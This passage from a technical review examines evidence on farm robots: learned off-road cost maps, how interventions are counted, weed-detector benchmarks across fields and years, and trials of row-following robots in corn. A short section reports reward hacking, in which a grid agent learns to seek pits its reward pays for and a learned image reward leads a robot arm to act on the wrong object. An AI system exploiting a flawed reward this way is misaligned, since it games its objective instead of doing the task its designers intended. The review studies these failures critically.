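On a farm, a map like this could send the robot across a smooth seedbed of young wheat to avoid the rutted track beside it. The height rule wouldn't prevent this, because the wheat is too short to trigger it. A heavy machine can also compact damp soil without bouncing, although a wheel-sinkage sensor might detect some of the compaction.

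### Costs inferred from expert driving

A third approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers the objective behind a driver's behaviour. It assumes that a good driver's route reflects what she thinks of the ground. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) trained such a system on roughly an hour of aggressive off-road driving.

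The software divides the ground around the vehicle into half-metre cells and uses laser measurements to describe each one by 12 features, such as height, slope and roughness. A network turns those features into a cost for each cell, and a planner uses the costs to find a route from where the expert was to where she was 7.5 seconds later. Training raises the cost of cells like those that only the planner's route crosses, and lowers the cost of cells like those that only the expert crossed. The process repeats until the planner's routes are similar to the expert's.

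Many different cost maps can explain the same hour of driving, so the team trained 16 networks and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty. They combined the predictions using *conditional value at risk*, the average of only the worst (or best) part of a range of outcomes. A setting of 0 averages all the networks' costs for a cell, 0.9 averages only the highest tenth, and −0.9 averages only the lowest tenth.

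In an invented example, ten networks all give a patch of gravel a cost of 2. For a patch of tall grass, eight of them predict 1 and two predict 6. At a setting of 0, the grass also costs 2. It costs 6 at 0.8 and 1 at −0.8, while the gravel stays at 2. A person can therefore send the vehicle round the grass or through it by changing this one number, using the same networks. The most cautious setting resembles the worst-case planning in inverse reward design.

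The vehicle behaved accordingly on a 1.6-kilometre course. At cautious settings it avoided moderately tall grass where it could, including a patch about 25 centimetres high that the baseline drove over, while at bold settings it drove through taller patches. The evidence on slopes comes from the maps, which penalised slopes more heavily relative to the surrounding ground as the setting became more cautious. When the team replaced the networks with simple weighted sums of the features, the maps hardly changed with the setting. The disagreement that drives this caution therefore depends partly on the type of model and does not directly measure how dangerous the ground is.

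The baseline, which treated tall objects as obstacles, needed 7 interventions. The learned maps needed 4 at the bold setting, 3 at the neutral one and 4 at the cautious one. Triest and colleagues did not determine how to choose the setting, but suggested that the choice depends on speed, surroundings and the operator's preference.

This approach is attractive for farms because a farmer who never drives on her lettuces has already shown that she values them, so nobody has to write that down. But the features must capture the differences she cares about. The 2023 system's 12 features describe shape and height but not colour, so it could barely distinguish a crop from a patch of weeds of similar shape. The choice of driver matters just as much. The expert data included pushing through tall grass and bushes, which is reasonable on an ATV test site but would badly damage the crop in a field of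 beans.

### Newer maps in the field

Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, extended the 2023 method with camera features, about four hours of expert driving from all four seasons, and a network that fills in ground the sensors can't see. They tested four versions on a 1.4-kilometre winter course with snow, vegetation and man-made obstacles:

| Version | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed |
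|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, no risk setting | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost rule | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Learned costs, without filling in unseen ground | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Learned costs with a risk setting | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |

Traffic cones on the trail caused much of the difference. The training data contained no cones, so the learned map without a risk setting gave them too low a cost, and the planned route went through them. With the risk setting, the vehicle drove around them. The abstract reports 80% fewer navigation errors, but this figure appears to count collisions twice, because every collision was also an intervention. Counting each event once gives a fall from 4 to 1, or 75%.

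The hand-designed rule did surprisingly well, needing only one intervention and driving the fastest of the four. It combines the predicted shape of the ground with the predicted terrain type, and the team used expert driving to tune its coefficients. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* compared planned routes with 356 that people had driven and found a modest advantage for learning. The learned map's routes had an average error of 61.3 metres, against 68.4 for the best alternative, and were closer to the human route in 62.5% of cases. However, the alternative's weights were tuned separately for each site, and a farmer with a new field would have to pay someone to tune them again.

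*TravSUITE* also changes its risk setting while driving. The software is more cautious at high speed and accepts more risk at low speed. This helps an ATV that has stopped in front of harmless brush. If a farm robot slowed in front of a dense crop, the same rule would gradually lower the penalty for pushing through, even though the farmer might prefer the robot to stop and call her.

Many cost maps handle speed poorly. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) points out that a map with a single cost for each place can give a slightly bumpy road a low cost but cannot indicate that a robot should drive along it slowly. *TravSUITE* addresses this by predicting a maximum speed for each cell as well as a cost.

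In the *FLINT* trials, Bonilla and colleagues compared four ways of labelling the images that train a map, using the same route, day and planner. One network learned from hand-drawn masks, and the other three learned from where a vehicle had driven. One of those three labelled only the strip under the wheels as passable, while the other two extended the label to the rest of the visible surface or to similar-looking patches. The hand-labelled network scored best on a standard set of off-road images. On the robot, it needed 7 interventions in about 1.1 kilometres, compared with 8 for the wheel-strip network and 3 for each of the two networks with extended labels.

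This is good evidence that an image score can pick the wrong map, although it comes from one route on one day. The trial also used driving labels from an ATV on a much smaller Husky robot, a mismatch the team had warned about.

### What an intervention count measures

The number of interventions often depends more on the course than on the map, so a count means little unless it is compared with others from the same course. In the 2022 trials, the vehicle needed 7.5 interventions per kilometre with the learned map on the Red course and 7.4 on the Green one, but only 2.9 with the supposedly worse baseline on the Blue one.

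The numbers are small even on the same ground. If each intervention were equally likely to happen with either map, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur about one time in three. Pooling all three courses gives 27 interventions against 16, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. The difference between 1 and 2 in the *TravSUITE* trial could easily be due to chance.

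The number of interventions also depends on the safety driver's instructions. In both the 2022 and 2023 trials, the driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or missed a waypoint by more than 4 metres. In the *TravSUITE* trial, the driver took over before a collision or when the vehicle stopped making progress. Under the *TravSUITE* rule, the vehicle's halt in the rain in the *MILER* trial would have counted as an intervention, but Steinecker and colleagues reported a total of zero. Drivers also judge for themselves whether a collision is imminent, so a nervous driver will intervene more often than a patient one.

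A count of interventions also doesn't measure how long each one lasted. In the *FLINT* trials, the wheel-strip network needed 8 interventions and the hand-labelled one 7, but the robot drove itself for only 87.5% of the route with the wheel-strip network, compared with 96.3% with the hand-labelled one. A person therefore had to do more than three times as much of the driving with the wheel-strip network.

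Counting interventions per hour instead of per kilometre can reverse a ranking. *TravSUITE*'s best version needed one intervention in 1.4 kilometres, while the best *FLINT* network needed three in 1.1, so *TravSUITE* looks nearly four times better per kilometre. But *TravSUITE*'s ATV covered its course in about five minutes and *FLINT*'s small robot took about half an hour, which gives roughly 12 interventions an hour for the ATV and 6 for the robot. These rates are very rough, but someone who has to leave other work to rescue a machine would care more about interventions per hour. Karnan reports only two manual interventions on a 3-mile trail, which is a better sign for a supervisor, although it was a demonstration without a competing method.

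None of the drivers' instructions mentioned crops or soil. In 2023, the number of interventions was almost the same at the bold, neutral and cautious risk settings, even though the vehicle drove through taller grass at the bold setting. If that grass had been barley, the number of interventions would not have reflected the most important difference between the settings, which is crop damage. A farm trial could use the same protocol and also record the number of crushed plants and the depth of the wheel tracks, which people can measure by hand after the run.

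### Demonstrated faults and inferred omissions

Reading an objective's formula is a good way to find gaps in it, but it doesn't prove that a robot will exploit them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) developed eight simple checks for rewards, applied them to 19 publications on self-driving vehicles, and found several common patterns of faulty design.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, sets a stricter test for reward hacking, under which the unwanted behaviour must be optimal for the reward as written. In its example, an agent on a small grid earns 20 points for falling into a pit. The best policy is to head for the nearest pit, and the agent learned to do so in all ten training runs. In another version, the agent's behaviour looked the same, but falling into the pit was not optimal, so something other than the reward was at fault. The tool's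 creators at first mistook that case for reward hacking.

*CriticHack* (2026) changed only the reward used to train a robot arm, keeping the task, layout and training method the same. Replacing the true reward with a learned reward that scores images increased by 9.2 percentage points the share of attempts in which the robot acted on the wrong object.

Of the outdoor trials, the 400-metre course from 2022 comes closest to this standard. The height map gave no cost to low vegetation, so the straight line was the best route by that measure, and the vehicle took it. Adding the learned costs changed the route. The researchers designed the course to bring out this difference, so the trial shows that a written driving objective can fail in this way, but not how often that happens.

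The case against *LeCropFollow*'s reward is weaker. Driving on target without collisions is still by far the best policy under its formula, and the preference for crashing over endless crawling matters only when those are the only choices. Its field trials recorded about five collisions per row in flowering corn, but the researchers traced these to causes such as hidden rows and rough ground and didn't test whether the reward contributed. Judging from the paper, the reward also lacks terms for plant damage and for asking for help. To find out whether these omissions matter, someone could train a second robot with a penalty for touching leaves, run both robots down the same rows and count the broken stalks.

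## Image benchmarks: how weed detection changes across fields and years

A well-chosen objective is little use if the robot's detector mistakes a cotton seedling for a weed. Researchers mostly test detectors on photographs, which cost much less than field trials and let other teams repeat a test exactly. Detectors usually score well on new photographs from the fields where their training images were taken, but they do worse, and sometimes fail almost completely, on photographs from other fields or later years.

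### How people train and score a detector

To train a weed detector, researchers photograph a field and draw a box around each weed. Training then adjusts a neural network until the boxes it predicts are close to the hand-drawn ones. The researchers hold back some photographs, often about 15%, for a final test. If they pick these at random, the test photographs will probably show the same soil, light and weed species as the training images, so a good score is weak evidence that the detector will work in any other field.

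*Intersection over union* (IoU) measures how well two boxes match. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person draws a box 10 centimetres square around a weed, and the detector draws a box of the same size 2 centimetres too far to the left. The boxes share 80 square centimetres and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67.

The detector also gives each box a confidence. *Precision* is the share of its boxes that contain a real weed, and *recall* is the share of real weeds it has found. In this invented example, a photograph contains four weeds and the detector draws five boxes:

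| Box, most confident first | What it contains | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weed | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Weed | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Crop plant | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Weed | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Bare soil | 0.60 | 0.75 |

*Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each weed found adds a quarter to recall and the missed weed adds nothing, so the area here is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.69. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the average of this figure over all the kinds of plant the detector has to find.

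A box counts as correct only if its IoU reaches a set threshold. For mAP50, the threshold is 0.5. mAP50:95 averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which makes it the more rigorous test according to *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026). If a detector found every weed with no false alarms but always put its box 2 centimetres too far left, giving an IoU of 0.67, it would score 1.0 on mAP50 but 0.4 on mAP50:95, because it would pass only four of the ten thresholds. That error would make no difference to a nozzle that sprays a wide strip, but it could make a laser miss the stem.

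Other software labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, a task called *segmentation*. The IoU for weeds is then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of pixels that both the software and the human labellers marked as weed, FP is the number that only the software marked, and FN is the number that only the people marked. Mean IoU averages the result over the categories, which are usually crop, weed and everything else.

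### Seven datasets and one detector

*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It uses seven public datasets with photographs of maize, cotton, beans, fallow ground, gardens and greenhouse seedlings. The tests between datasets used YOLO26s, a compact detector fast enough for a moving robot.

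Some of the datasets label a single weed species and one labels twelve, so a detector trained on one dataset could not produce the right names for another. The team therefore relabelled every weed as "weed" and removed the crop labels. The crop plants were still in the photographs, and if the detector drew a box around one, it counted as a false alarm.

YOLO26s had an average mAP50:95 of 0.603 when the training and test photographs came from the same dataset, and 0.148 when they came from different datasets. A few cross-dataset combinations did much better. A detector trained on five weed species on fallow ground scored 0.562 on a dataset of Palmer amaranth, and one trained on cotton weeds scored 0.551 on the same dataset. Both training sets include Palmer amaranth. The other 40 cross-dataset combinations averaged about 0.13.

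Successful transfer in one direction also did not guarantee success in the other. Detectors trained on ACRE, a set of robot photographs of maize and beans, did relatively badly elsewhere, while those trained on cotton weeds or garden weeds did relatively well. A company that wants to sell a cotton weeder to bean growers therefore has to test it in beans, even if a bean detector has worked well in cotton.

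Part of the drop may come from labelling rather than from the plants. The four datasets that produced the detectors that transferred best average between one and three labelled plants per photograph, while ACRE averages 57. In crowded scenes, labellers must decide whether a clump is one weed or several. Suppose three weeds of equal size stand side by side and the labellers drew a box around each. A detector trained on images where whole clumps were boxed would draw one large box, with an IoU of about one-third for each weed. The benchmark would record three missed weeds and a false alarm, even though a sprayer using that box would treat all three weeds.

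Zdraveska and colleagues list annotation style among the influences on transfer but don't measure how much of the drop it causes. They also report transfer only as mAP50:95, which penalises loose boxes. Someone could isolate the effect of annotation style by relabelling a few hundred photographs according to another dataset's rules and scoring the same detector again.

The team then trained a single detector on photographs from all seven datasets. It scored 0.765 on Palmer amaranth, compared with 0.723 for a detector trained only on that dataset, and 0.828 on garden weeds, compared with 0.815. On ACRE it scored only 0.324. Its average over the seven test sets was 0.623, barely above the 0.603 for separate detectors.

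One detector that works on seven datasets is still much more convenient than seven detectors. However, it was trained on some images from every dataset in the test, whereas a manufacturer doesn't have labelled images from a farm it has never visited. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh would be closer to that situation.

### A new year in the same barley fields

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the labelling problem in *BAWSeg* by using the same rules and type of camera throughout. They flew a drone over two commercial barley paddocks in Western Australia every year from 2020 to 2023. Annotators marked barley, ryegrass (the weed) and everything else. From 120 metres up, each pixel covers about 6 centimetres of ground, so the images show patches of weeds better than single seedlings.

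When trained on images from all four years, the network had a weed IoU of 0.635 on parts of the paddocks left out of training. When trained only on 2020 to 2022, it scored 0.544 on 2023. The network trained on all four years scored 0.632 and 0.638 on the two 2023 paddocks, so that year's images weren't unusually difficult. If the missed areas and false alarms were equal in size, the drop from 0.635 to 0.544 means the network found about 70% of the ryegrass area instead of about 78%.

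Overall accuracy, the share of all pixels labeled correctly, fell only from 0.946 to 0.936 in the new season. Accuracy is a poor guide to weed detection because weeds cover so little of the field. If 5% of the pixels are weeds, a network that labels every weed as barley and everything else correctly is 95% accurate, but its weed IoU is 0 and a sprayer that relied on it would never spray.

The reported accuracy also seems too high. No category in the 2023 test had an IoU above 0.832, so accuracy can't exceed about 0.91 when every pixel gets exactly one label. Wang and colleagues may have calculated accuracy and IoU in different ways. They also describe the decline as concentrated in the weeds, but the IoU for "everything else" fell slightly more than the IoU for weeds, from 0.794 to 0.700. Barley's fell only from 0.847 to 0.832.

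Changing the paddock but not the years had a smaller effect, and weed IoU was 0.576 or 0.584 depending on the direction. The study didn't test a change of both paddock and year, which a machine would face on a new farm in a new season. It held back only one year, so its results don't measure how much the drop varies from year to year.

### Confidence in an unfamiliar maize field

*WeedsGalore* (Celikkan, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a segmentation network on drone photographs of a maize field in Potsdam, Germany, in 2023, then tested it on another maize field in 2024, at later growth stages. Herbicide had removed most of the weeds from half of the second field, and weeds had taken over the other half.

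Mean IoU was about 80% in the original field and 52.6% in the new one. IoU fell from about 75% to 54.8% for weeds and from about 70% to 35.7% for maize. The new-field figures are rough estimates, because the team labelled only six patches there, covering 90 square metres. In the barley study, by contrast, the network still recognised the crop well in a new year.

The team also built a *probabilistic* version of the network. It randomly switches off half of the signals at several points, analyses each image five times and averages the results. Where the results differ, it reports high uncertainty. In the new field, this version raised mean IoU to 58.8% and maize IoU to 50.4%. In the original field, it changed mean IoU by less than half a percentage point. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of training with signals switched off, which can make a network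 less dependent on the details of its training images.

A detector is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Celikkan and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The software sorts n predictions into groups Bₘ of similar confidence. For each group, acc is the share of correct predictions, conf is the average confidence, and |Bₘ| is the number of predictions. Suppose half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 70% of those are correct, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of those are correct. The error is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.1.

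In the new field, the probabilistic version reduced the calibration error from 0.129 to 0.089, but every version had an error below 0.01 in the original field. The network's confidence was therefore least trustworthy in the new field, where a robot would most need it.

The network often missed maize plants where weeds covered the ground completely. Its predictions were also very uncertain in those places, and Celikkan and colleagues suggest that a weeder could respond by not spraying there. That would protect the maize but leave the worst patches untreated.

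*Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes software that can output a set of labels, such as "weed or crop". The software adjusts the sets so that they contain the true label 90% of the time, which is meant to be a firmer assurance than a confidence score. This works if the new images are similar to those used for the adjustment, but on some farms the share of sets containing the true label was far from 90%. Of the three spraying rules the study compared, only spraying whenever "weed" appeared in the set had a formal guarantee of covering the weeds, but it also sprayed the most ground unnecessarily.

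### Restoring performance with new labels

When a detector does badly in a new field, someone can label photographs from that field and train it further. Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, measured how many labelled images this takes, using drone surveys of cotton and soybean fields in the same region of Mississippi. They also used a public dataset of cotton weeds photographed from ground level. These are their mAP50 scores, as percentages:

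| Original training → new field | No new labels | 5 images | 25 images | All images | Trained on new field only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton → soybean | 57.8 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| Ground-level cotton → soybean | 6.0 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| Soybean → cotton | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 35.1 | 37.4 |

After training on 25 soybean images, the cotton detector did slightly better on soybean than a detector trained only on the full soybean set. Adding 25 images barely improved detection on cotton, but the cotton images were hard for any detector, since even one trained on all of them scored only 37.4. A farmer who labels 25 images and sees no improvement would not know whether to label 25 more or give up.

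The result also depended on more than 25 labelled images. In each run, the team picked the best version of the detector by testing it on a separate set of labelled images from the new field, which a farmer with 25 labels wouldn't have. The new labels came from the same survey as the test images, so the study can't show whether they would still help a year later. The barley results suggest that part of the benefit would fade.

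Prabhakar and colleagues also tried two methods that adapt a detector using unlabelled photographs of the new field. On soybean, one method lowered the cotton detector's score from 57.8 to 50.3, and the other lowered it to 42.8. On the ground-level cotton photographs, one of them raised the score from 31.8 to 42.3. The team used default settings, and tuning might have helped. But they point out that the people who run these systems are often agronomists rather than machine-learning specialists, so a method that needs careful tuning for each field is hard to recommend.

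### Larger crop models

These detectors may have been trained on too few plants, and a much larger model might work in any field. In *FoMo4Wheat*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a *foundation model*, a large general model that others can adapt to particular tasks, on 2.5 million wheat photographs from 30 sites in ten countries. The photographs needed no labels, because the model was trained partly by reconstructing hidden areas of an image.

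The model's clearest advantage was that it needed fewer labels afterwards. In a test of recognising wheat growth stages, it scored 95.1 with a quarter of the labelled photographs, while a general-purpose model scored 95.6 with all of them. If the same were true of weeds, adapting a machine to a new farm would be cheaper.

On a dataset of crops and weeds, the largest wheat model had a mean IoU of 70.0%, compared with 64.5% for the general-purpose model. It scored between 78% and 90% on the crops, but its scores on the weeds varied much more. It scored only 10% on mercuries, and 38% on poppies compared with the general-purpose model's 50%. The training and test photographs came from the same Austrian dataset, so these scores don't measure how well the model would work on a new farm.

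Han and colleagues did test a change of camera, but for detecting wheat heads rather than weeds. After training on photographs taken near the ground, the largest model's average precision was 36.6 on similar photographs, 35.4 on drone photographs from 6 metres up and 28.3 on those from 10 metres. This decline is much smaller than in the seven-dataset benchmark. The wheat photographs can't explain much of the difference, because the general-purpose model declined by nearly the same amount, from 36.0 to 27.4.

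Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DepthCropSeg++*, report more impressive numbers. Their model has a mean IoU of 93.1% on a large mixed test set and 90.1% on night-time soybean images, which they describe as an unseen crop. (They also list soybean among the species in their training data, so the new element may have been the night-time conditions rather than the crop.)

The task, however, is only to separate plants from background. Thistles and soybean plants both count as "crop", so a sprayer that relied on this model alone could not tell them apart. The model also processes only 1.44 images a second on a powerful workstation. At the corn robot's target speed of 0.9 m/s, that would be about one image every 60 centimetres. Han and colleagues likewise say that even a small version of their model is too demanding for the computers usually found on field machines.

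A model that reliably finds plants could still do part of a weeder's job. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) describes a system for rice paddies that learns to recognise only rice and treats as weed anything it does not confidently label as rice. It could handle weed species that nobody had photographed, but it would also spray any rice plant it failed to recognise. That risk may be small if rice behaves like the barley in Western Australia, and serious if it behaves like the maize in Potsdam. When confidence is low, this design sprays, whereas Celikkan and colleagues suggest not spraying.

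### Why the better score can belong to the worse weeder

*Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* calls herbicide damage to a rice plant categorically worse than a missed weed, and criticises the foundational papers in its area for ignoring this difference in training, scoring and deciding when to spray. The usual image scores don't reflect the harm of mistaking a crop for a weed either. In the seven-dataset benchmark, a weed box around a bean plant counts as a false alarm, just like one around a stone, though only the first could lead to the loss of a bean plant. The maize network had a mean IoU of 82.9% in the original Potsdam field, but it labelled 13% of the maize pixels there as weeds.

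Suppose a bed contains 100 weeds and 1,000 lettuces, and two detectors guide the same mechanical hoe. A missed weed costs the grower 1 unit and a lost lettuce costs 5. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Weeds found | 90 | 75 |
| Lettuces marked as weeds | 10 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average precision | At least 0.81 | At most 0.75 |
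| Cost of missed weeds | 10 | 25 |
| Cost of lost lettuces | 50 | 5 |
| Total cost | 60 | 30 |

A has the better average precision but costs the grower twice as much. A's average precision is at least 0.81, because its precision is still 0.9 when it has found 90% of the weeds, while B's average precision can't exceed its recall. B is the better weeder whenever losing a lettuce costs the grower more than about 1.7 times as much as missing a weed. A could be the better choice in a densely sown crop, where one plant hardly matters, or against a weed that sheds thousands of seeds.

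The grower could try to reduce A's total cost by having the hoe act only on A's most confident detections. This works if A is less confident about the lettuces it mistakes for weeds than about the actual weeds. If it is equally confident about both, hoeing only 75 weeds would still destroy about eight lettuces, and the total cost would rise to about 67.

With these costs, if a plant has probability p of being a weed, removing it has an expected cost of 5(1 − p) and leaving it has an expected cost of p. The hoe should therefore remove the plant only if p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. This rule needs well-calibrated confidence scores. If only 70% of the plants scored at 0.9 in a new field are weeds, the hoe will still remove them all, at an expected cost of 1.5 per plant instead of 0.7 for leaving them.

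A moving robot also photographs each plant several times. If a detector finds a weed in 70% of images and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of finding that weed at least once in three images. But if a single detection triggers the hoe, a 2% chance per image of mistaking a lettuce for a weed becomes an almost 6% chance of destroying the lettuce. Real errors are rarely independent, since a leaf may hide a weed in all three images. The result in the field could therefore be better or worse than the image score suggests.

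The machinery also adds errors. The Georgia robot's laser sometimes missed its target, but an image benchmark would still have counted a missed weed as a success if it had been detected correctly.

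## Trials of row-following robots as crops grow and are harvested

A robot that steers by camera can run into the crop within a second or two of misreading an image. Trials in crop rows therefore count collisions and the times someone had to put the robot back on course, which matter more to a farmer than its accuracy on photographs.

Most of these trials use small robots that drive beneath the leaves of tall corn, often between rows only 75 centimetres apart. Satellite positioning is unreliable there because the plants scatter the signals, so the robots have to find the rows with their own sensors.

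### How the robots steer

*Demonstrating CropFollow++* (Sivakumar, Gasparino and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reduces each camera image to three key points: the vanishing point, where the rows seem to meet in the distance, and the two points where the left and right rows cross the edge of the image. For each key point, a neural network produces a *heatmap*, a grid of values for how likely the point is to lie in each cell. The software keeps only the cell with the highest value.

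The key points give the robot its direction and its position between the rows. Sivakumar, Magistri and colleagues, in *AdaCropFollow*, set out the geometry, which amounts to this:

ψ = arctan((u_V − c) / f)

d = (c − u_L) / (u_R − u_L)

Here u_V, u_L and u_R are the horizontal positions of the vanishing point and the left and right row points, c is the centre of the image, and f is the camera's focal length, all in pixels. ψ is the angle between the robot's heading and the row. d is 0 when the camera is over the left row and 1 when it is over the right one. (The software first corrects the image for the robot's tilt and, for d, turns it to face along the row.)

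Suppose f is 200 pixels and the network puts the vanishing point 100 pixels too far to the right. The heading estimate is then wrong by about 27 degrees. A robot travelling at 0.9 m/s that turned to match this estimate would drift sideways at 0.4 m/s and reach the plants in about a second.

*CROW* (Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2025) uses a laser scanner instead of a camera. It plots the points where the beam hits something in the next few metres, and a network fits two parallel lines to them. The robot then heads for a point midway between the lines. The team trained the network on about 21,000 computer-generated patterns of dots, so nobody had to label data from real fields. The design assumes that the rows are evenly spaced and that there are no people, dogs or other moving things in the robot's path. It interprets each scan without using earlier ones.

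LeCropFollow uses the same heatmaps as CropFollow++ but passes all 13,440 values to the rest of the software. One network condenses these values and the robot's previous command into an internal description, and another predicts how a given action would change that description. Up to 20 times a second, the planner predicts how 256 short drives would go, scores them using what it learned from its reward in simulation, and carries out the first step of a blend of the best ones.

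### Confident mistakes from unclear images

Keeping only the highest value in a heatmap can turn a vague picture into a definite instruction. In this invented example, the heatmap has five columns:

| View | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear row | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Leaf in front of the camera | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1 |

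The steering software receives a single column in both cases, even though the second choice is little better than a guess. If column 5 scores slightly higher in the next image, the robot may swerve the other way. *LeCropFollow* attributes most row-following failures in irregular fields to this loss of information.

That account slightly understates CropFollow++, which has a confidence measure for detecting when leaves block the view. In the example, ignoring any peak below 0.5 would catch the second case, but not a sharp peak in the wrong place, and there is evidence that such peaks are common.

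*AdaCropFollow* trained a key-point network on early-season corn, then adapted it to late-season fields by training it on its own predictions. When these were selected by confidence alone, the left and right row points in one field were still off by about a fifth of the image on average. The errors fell to 3% and 4% when the method also used the known row spacing and camera height to check whether the predicted rows were a plausible distance apart, and corrected the predictions to fit.

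Sivakumar and colleagues found that, without adaptation, the early-season CropFollow++ network's estimates of the robot's position in late-season corn were off by 18% to 26% of the distance between rows, or 13 to 20 centimetres for rows 75 centimetres apart. Their adaptation method reduced the error to between 4 and 6 centimetres, using less than a minute of unlabelled driving images and about five minutes of computing. They measured these errors on recorded images, so the number of collisions the method would prevent is unknown. The same kind of seasonal shift affects weed detectors, but weeds don't grow at a known spacing that software can check.

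Average errors also hide the rare image that causes a crash. In *CA-Cut*, Mamo and Choi (2025) trained a similar network on images partly covered by ten black squares to imitate leaves, with five around the rows and five in random places. The average error fell from 31.4 to 19.8 pixels in images 1,280 pixels wide. A version trained with squares only in random places averaged 25 pixels of error, but in one image it put both row points more than 600 pixels from their correct positions.

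### Flowering corn in 2026

The *LeCropFollow* team, mostly from the University of São Paulo, ran all three systems in the same Brazilian cornfield. Each made 12 runs along rows 74.6 metres long, while the corn was flowering and its lower leaves often blocked the sensors. The earlier figures in this table come from each system's own paper:

| System | Mean collisions per run, 2026 | Metres per collision, 2026 | Metres per collision, earlier test |
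|---|---|---|---|
| LeCropFollow | 5.1 | 14.7 | None |
| CropFollow++ | 5.3 | 14.1 | About 146 |
| CROW | 6.5 | 11.5 | 34.5 |

The difference between 5.1 and 5.3 is far too small to be meaningful. CROW's extra 1.4 collisions are harder to attribute to chance, although repeated runs in one small field are not fully independent. A tie is still a respectable result for LeCropFollow, because the team tuned the other two systems for the field but used LeCropFollow unchanged from the simulator.

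All three would be exhausting to supervise. LeCropFollow collided at least three times in every run, and the farthest it drove without a collision was 38.9 metres, about half a row. At its target speed, it drove for about 16 seconds on average before someone had to put it back in the middle of the row. A hectare with rows 75 centimetres apart contains about 13.3 kilometres of row, so covering it at this rate would take about 900 resets.

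CropFollow++ had looked much closer to practical use. In its 2024 test, it collided 13 times in about 1.9 kilometres of late-season crop, while its predecessor, CropFollow, collided 33 times. *Lessons from Deploying CropFollow++* (2024) describes a large-scale deployment on several robots that planted cover crops under the canopy. Sivakumar and colleagues put the total distance at 25 kilometres.

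Results for the same system can also vary widely between trials. *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots* (Sivakumar, Modi and colleagues, 2021) reported 485 metres per intervention for the original CropFollow, but in the late-season test three years later it collided about every 58 metres. The difference may come partly from the season and partly from counting collisions instead of interventions.

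*LeCropFollow* attributes the poor 2026 results to uneven ground and dense leaves, whereas earlier studies typically used flatter, more uniform fields. The leaves can't be the whole explanation, because Sivakumar and colleagues also described their 2024 test fields as challenging, with significant occlusion. Uneven ground is a more plausible cause, but other things changed too. CROW's original field test was in Illinois, with a different laser scanner. Affonso and colleagues considered errors of up to 1.5 centimetres in its row lines negligible for rows 1.8 metres apart, but the Brazilian rows were less than half that far apart. CROW's results also varied widely within its first trial, from no collisions to six in a 115-metre row, and were best where there were fewest weeds. Running one robot in both an earlier test field and a newer one during the same week would show how much of the decline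 comes from the field.

### A gap in the row

The three systems differed much more at a place where 8.7 metres of the left-hand row was missing or degraded. Each crossed it 15 times, with the runs divided between flowering and harvested corn:

| System | Crossings without a collision |
|---|---|
| LeCropFollow | 14 of 15 |
| CROW | 8 of 15 |
| CropFollow++ | 1 of 15 |

Where a crop row was missing, CropFollow++ lost a consistent vanishing point and steered into the neighbouring rows. LeCropFollow made small corrections and kept a steady heading until the row resumed. CROW, which looks at a window three metres square, got through when at least one row stayed within the laser's view.

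The team interprets this as evidence that discarding the heatmap's uncertainty causes the failures, but their further tests complicate that interpretation. A version of LeCropFollow that looked only one step ahead did about as badly as CropFollow++, and a version with no planner did worst. Both received the full heatmap, so the extra information wasn't enough on its own. The team acknowledges that planning was the main source of the improvement. They didn't test a planner that received only the three key points, which would have shown whether the full heatmap was needed.

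Fifteen crossings of one gap are good evidence that LeCropFollow can handle that gap repeatedly, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a gap on both sides or one at a bend. The robot also did not signal any uncertainty, so a farmer watching it cross would see a smooth drive and might not realise that it could no longer detect half the row.

### Misread rows and rough ground

LeCropFollow's near-tie with CropFollow++ over whole rows is surprising given its large advantage at the gap, but the causes of the collisions help to explain it. The team reviewed the recordings by hand and assigned each collision a main cause. Perception failures, in which the software misread the rows or leaves blocked its view, caused 29 collisions for LeCropFollow and 70 for the key-point method. Physical failures included swerves caused by ruts or fallen stalks, motors that couldn't follow the planned path,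 and bad starting positions.

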